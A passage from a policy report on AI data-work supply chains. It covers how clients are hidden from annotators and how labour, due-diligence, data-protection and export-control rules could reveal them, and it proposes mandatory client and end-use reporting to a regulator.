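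When SOMO asked Amazon about its data work, the company referred to its supply chain standards, which require suppliers to keep workplaces safe and treat workers with respect. A vendor could presumably meet those requirements without telling workers that Amazon was the client.

A list of vendors would also leave the clients of many projects unidentified. On the platform of Telus, a Canadian vendor, Dias found a project called Spoofy Doo that paid Egyptians $50 to record videos imitating security-camera footage. Google is one of Telus's biggest clients, but that doesn't show that Google ordered the videos. A list would tell an inspector which vendors' records to examine, but the inspector would still have to match each project to a client.

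Dias joined the groups where workers help each other with tasks and found that Brazilians working through Appen were fact-checking posts and advertisements for Meta at about 10 cents each. Appen and Meta declined to answer her questions about the work, and Appen's terms forbid workers to discuss confidential information in outside groups.

Silva suggests that governments use their purchasing to press for openness. A ministry could refuse to buy an AI system unless the developer named its data vendors. This would affect only developers that want the government's business, but many of the largest do.

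### Due diligence and labour rules

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive will require very large companies to look for human rights abuses among their suppliers and act on what they find. Silva thinks it could make data-work chains more accountable, even though the EU has weakened it. Under changes agreed in December 2025, companies must comply from July 2029, and those based outside the EU are covered only if their turnover there exceeds €1.5 billion a year. Silva expects the directive to cover the big technology companies. Most vendors are much too small to be covered, and even Mercor probably earns too little in Europe.

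A client could probably comply without revealing its name to workers. It would have to find out how its vendors treated them, but it could send auditors who did not say whom they represented. The audits might still help an inspector, because a client that had audited its vendors could hardly deny knowing who they were.

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour, adopted a convention on platform work on 12 June 2026. Eurofound's *Adoption of ILO Convention No 193* (2026) explains that the convention applies to all digital labour platforms, whether their workers are employees or self-employed. Digital Watch's *ILO adopts Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026* says that the work it addresses includes data work. The convention should be more relevant to Outlier's contractors than to people in the offices of an outsourcing firm, because such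 a firm is not a platform.

Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) lists pay, safety, social security, management by algorithm and the correct classification of workers among the convention's main subjects. It does not list the client's identity. Garcia (2026), in *ILO adopts a convention setting standards for the gig economy*, notes that countries must ratify the convention and write it into their own law. A government could add a duty to name the client when it does so, but until then the convention gives workers little they can enforce.

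Kenya could act without waiting for the ILO. Ngugi reports that The Oversight Lab wants tighter regulation of the country's outsourcing industry, because workers now have to pursue a contractor instead of the company that benefits from their work. But the government also wants the industry to grow. Arends describes officials celebrating a $10 million pledge, tied to 2,000 jobs, from ADEC Innovations, an outsourcing company based in the Philippines. Kings Korodi, who co-founded a group that organises data workers, told Arends that the government is slow to regulate because it wants such investment. Otieno, Chukunzira and Saba (2026) report in *Accordi poco trasparenti tra Nairobi e le big tech* that the lawsuit against Sama came to the attention of Kenya's president.

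The government's worry about losing work is reasonable. Silva notes that technology companies can quickly move data work across borders, so if Kenya alone made vendors name their clients, a client that wanted secrecy could send the work to another country. A rule in the United States would be harder to avoid, because most of the vendors on Silva's map have their headquarters there.

### Identity checks on workers

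Companies in these chains already check identities, but mostly those of the workers. Grace, the night-shift worker at Sama, gave a biometric scan when she arrived for work. Outlier asks its contractors for identification and selfies, though people still rent and sell accounts. Silva found that Amazon checks the cybersecurity of data-work vendors in its cloud marketplace and whether their employees sign non-disclosure agreements. Nothing in Silva's account suggests that Amazon also checks whether those employees know who the customer is.

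In October 2026 the European privacy group noyb brought complaints against Scale AI over how Outlier tracks its workers, who number 900,000 according to Euronews' *Why should Big Tech know what you're working on?* (2026). noyb alleges that Scale spies on the people who train AI. Scale's privacy policy lets it identify a worker to a customer without naming the customer to the worker.

Data protection law can also help workers identify clients. People in the EU have a right to ask a company who has received their personal data. In a 2023 case against the Austrian postal service, the EU's Court of Justice held that companies must normally name the actual recipients, not just the kind of organisation they are. If Scale has given a customer the personal data of an Outlier contractor in Europe, the contractor should be able to find out which customer.

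This is one of the few existing duties that could make a vendor name its client to a worker before any dispute. It applies only if the vendor has passed the worker's personal data to the client, which it does not need to do to deliver labels or an environment. Someone working on a rented account would have a further problem, because the data would belong to the account's owner.

| Duty | Who has to act | When it could reveal the client |
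|---|---|---|
| Employment law in Kenya | The companies that workers sue | After a dispute, and mainly if workers already know the client |
| Transparency index | Nobody, since answers are voluntary | When a developer agrees to name its vendors |
| EU due diligence directive | Very large companies, from July 2029 | When an audit or its records connect the client to a vendor |
| ILO platform-work convention | Platforms in countries that ratify it | If national law adds such a duty |
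| EU data protection law | The company holding the worker's data | On request, if it gave that data to the client |

### The American rule on remote access to chips

American export controls now depend on who uses an AI chip as well as who buys it. Chinese labs had been able to rent Nvidia's chips in data centres abroad. Under a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, advanced chips need a licence if they are for a data centre that supplies significant computing power to Chinese companies (described by the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). To comply, somebody has to find out who the data centre's customers are.

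Dagher's proposed customer checks would do something similar for training data, but they are not law.

A data rule would be harder to enforce than the chip rule. A data centre operator keeps the chips, sees which accounts use them over time, and can cut a customer off. A vendor that has delivered an environment in a Docker container may never see it again, so it would have to rely on what the buyer said at the sale. The buyer could also pass on a copy the next day.

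The two rules would also need different information. The chip rule depends on whether a Chinese company receives the computing power, which ownership records can help establish, while a ban on agents would depend on what the buyer did with the data. A company could lawfully use a set of tasks to test an AI tool in March, then unlawfully use the same tasks to train an agent in June.

### A duty to report the client and the end use

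A law could require vendors to tell workers the client's name and the end use, or to report both to a regulator. The sociologist Milagros Miceli told Dias that all workers should know who they are working for and how much profit their work generates. Knowing this would let people decide what they are willing to do. Lemma might have stayed in Ethiopia if the advertisement had named Facebook and described the job.

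Reports to a regulator would help an inspector more, because they would also cover orders that the workers did not understand. The regulator could add up the parts of an order that a client had split among ten vendors. It could require developers to list what they bought and vendors to list what they sold, and then investigate any sale that appeared on only one list.

Mandatory reports could help inspectors a great deal if most intermediaries complied, because every link would be easier to follow. In the earlier, invented example of an undivided order, raising the chance of following each link from 50 to 80 percent made an inspector about four times as likely to reach the client, and mandatory reports might bring a similar improvement.

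Developers would object that their orders are trade secrets, and Google's break with Scale shows that they take this seriously. The objection is strongest against naming the client to workers. Project Dolphin had 1,500 contractors, and a name known to that many people would probably reach a competitor. But the need for secrecy varies. Toloka showed workers many of its clients' names for years and still attracted customers.

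A confidential report to a regulator would answer much of this objection. Tax authorities already hold companies' financial secrets on similar terms. The vendor could give workers a registration number for each order in place of the client's name. A worker who could not get paid, or who suspected that a task was illegal, could give the number to the regulator, which would know whom to contact. Miceli wants more than this, but it would at least have given Dawn Alderson, the salon owner who received nothing for 37 datasets, a regulator to ask.

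The register would be a risk because hackers could steal it, as they stole Mercor's data, and see what every major lab was buying. It would be safer for the regulator to collect only the names of the parties, the size of the order and a short description of its purpose, and to leave the tasks and instructions with the vendor until an inspector needed them.

The description would have to be specific, because a true but vague one can hide the end use. A form could include questions about whether the buyer will train or only test a model on the tasks, how many steps the model will take on its own, and whether the buyer may resell the data. The vendor would also have to update its report when the client changed its instructions, a situation that Sama's new sales vetting may not have covered.

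Buyers could still lie. A broker could report itself as the client and claim to be building its own product, and a vendor that relied on the broker for half its revenue would have little reason to question this. The regulator would have to check whether the broker had the engineers and computing power to use what it had bought. But a false report would be an offence, and an inspector could prove it by showing that the broker had passed the environments on, without having to prove that anyone had secretly trained an agent.

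Some middlemen would not report anything. The informal recruiters in Kenya did not even give annotators contracts. Such middlemen are probably a bigger problem for labelling than for agent training, because a company that can build and repair a simulated office usually has permanent staff and other customers, so it has more to lose.

The law could deal with some of these middlemen by making developers responsible too. If developers could train only on data with a documented source, cautious ones would stop buying from unregistered suppliers. This requirement would do little to deter a developer already willing to break a ban on agents, but its staff might be able to report the missing records.
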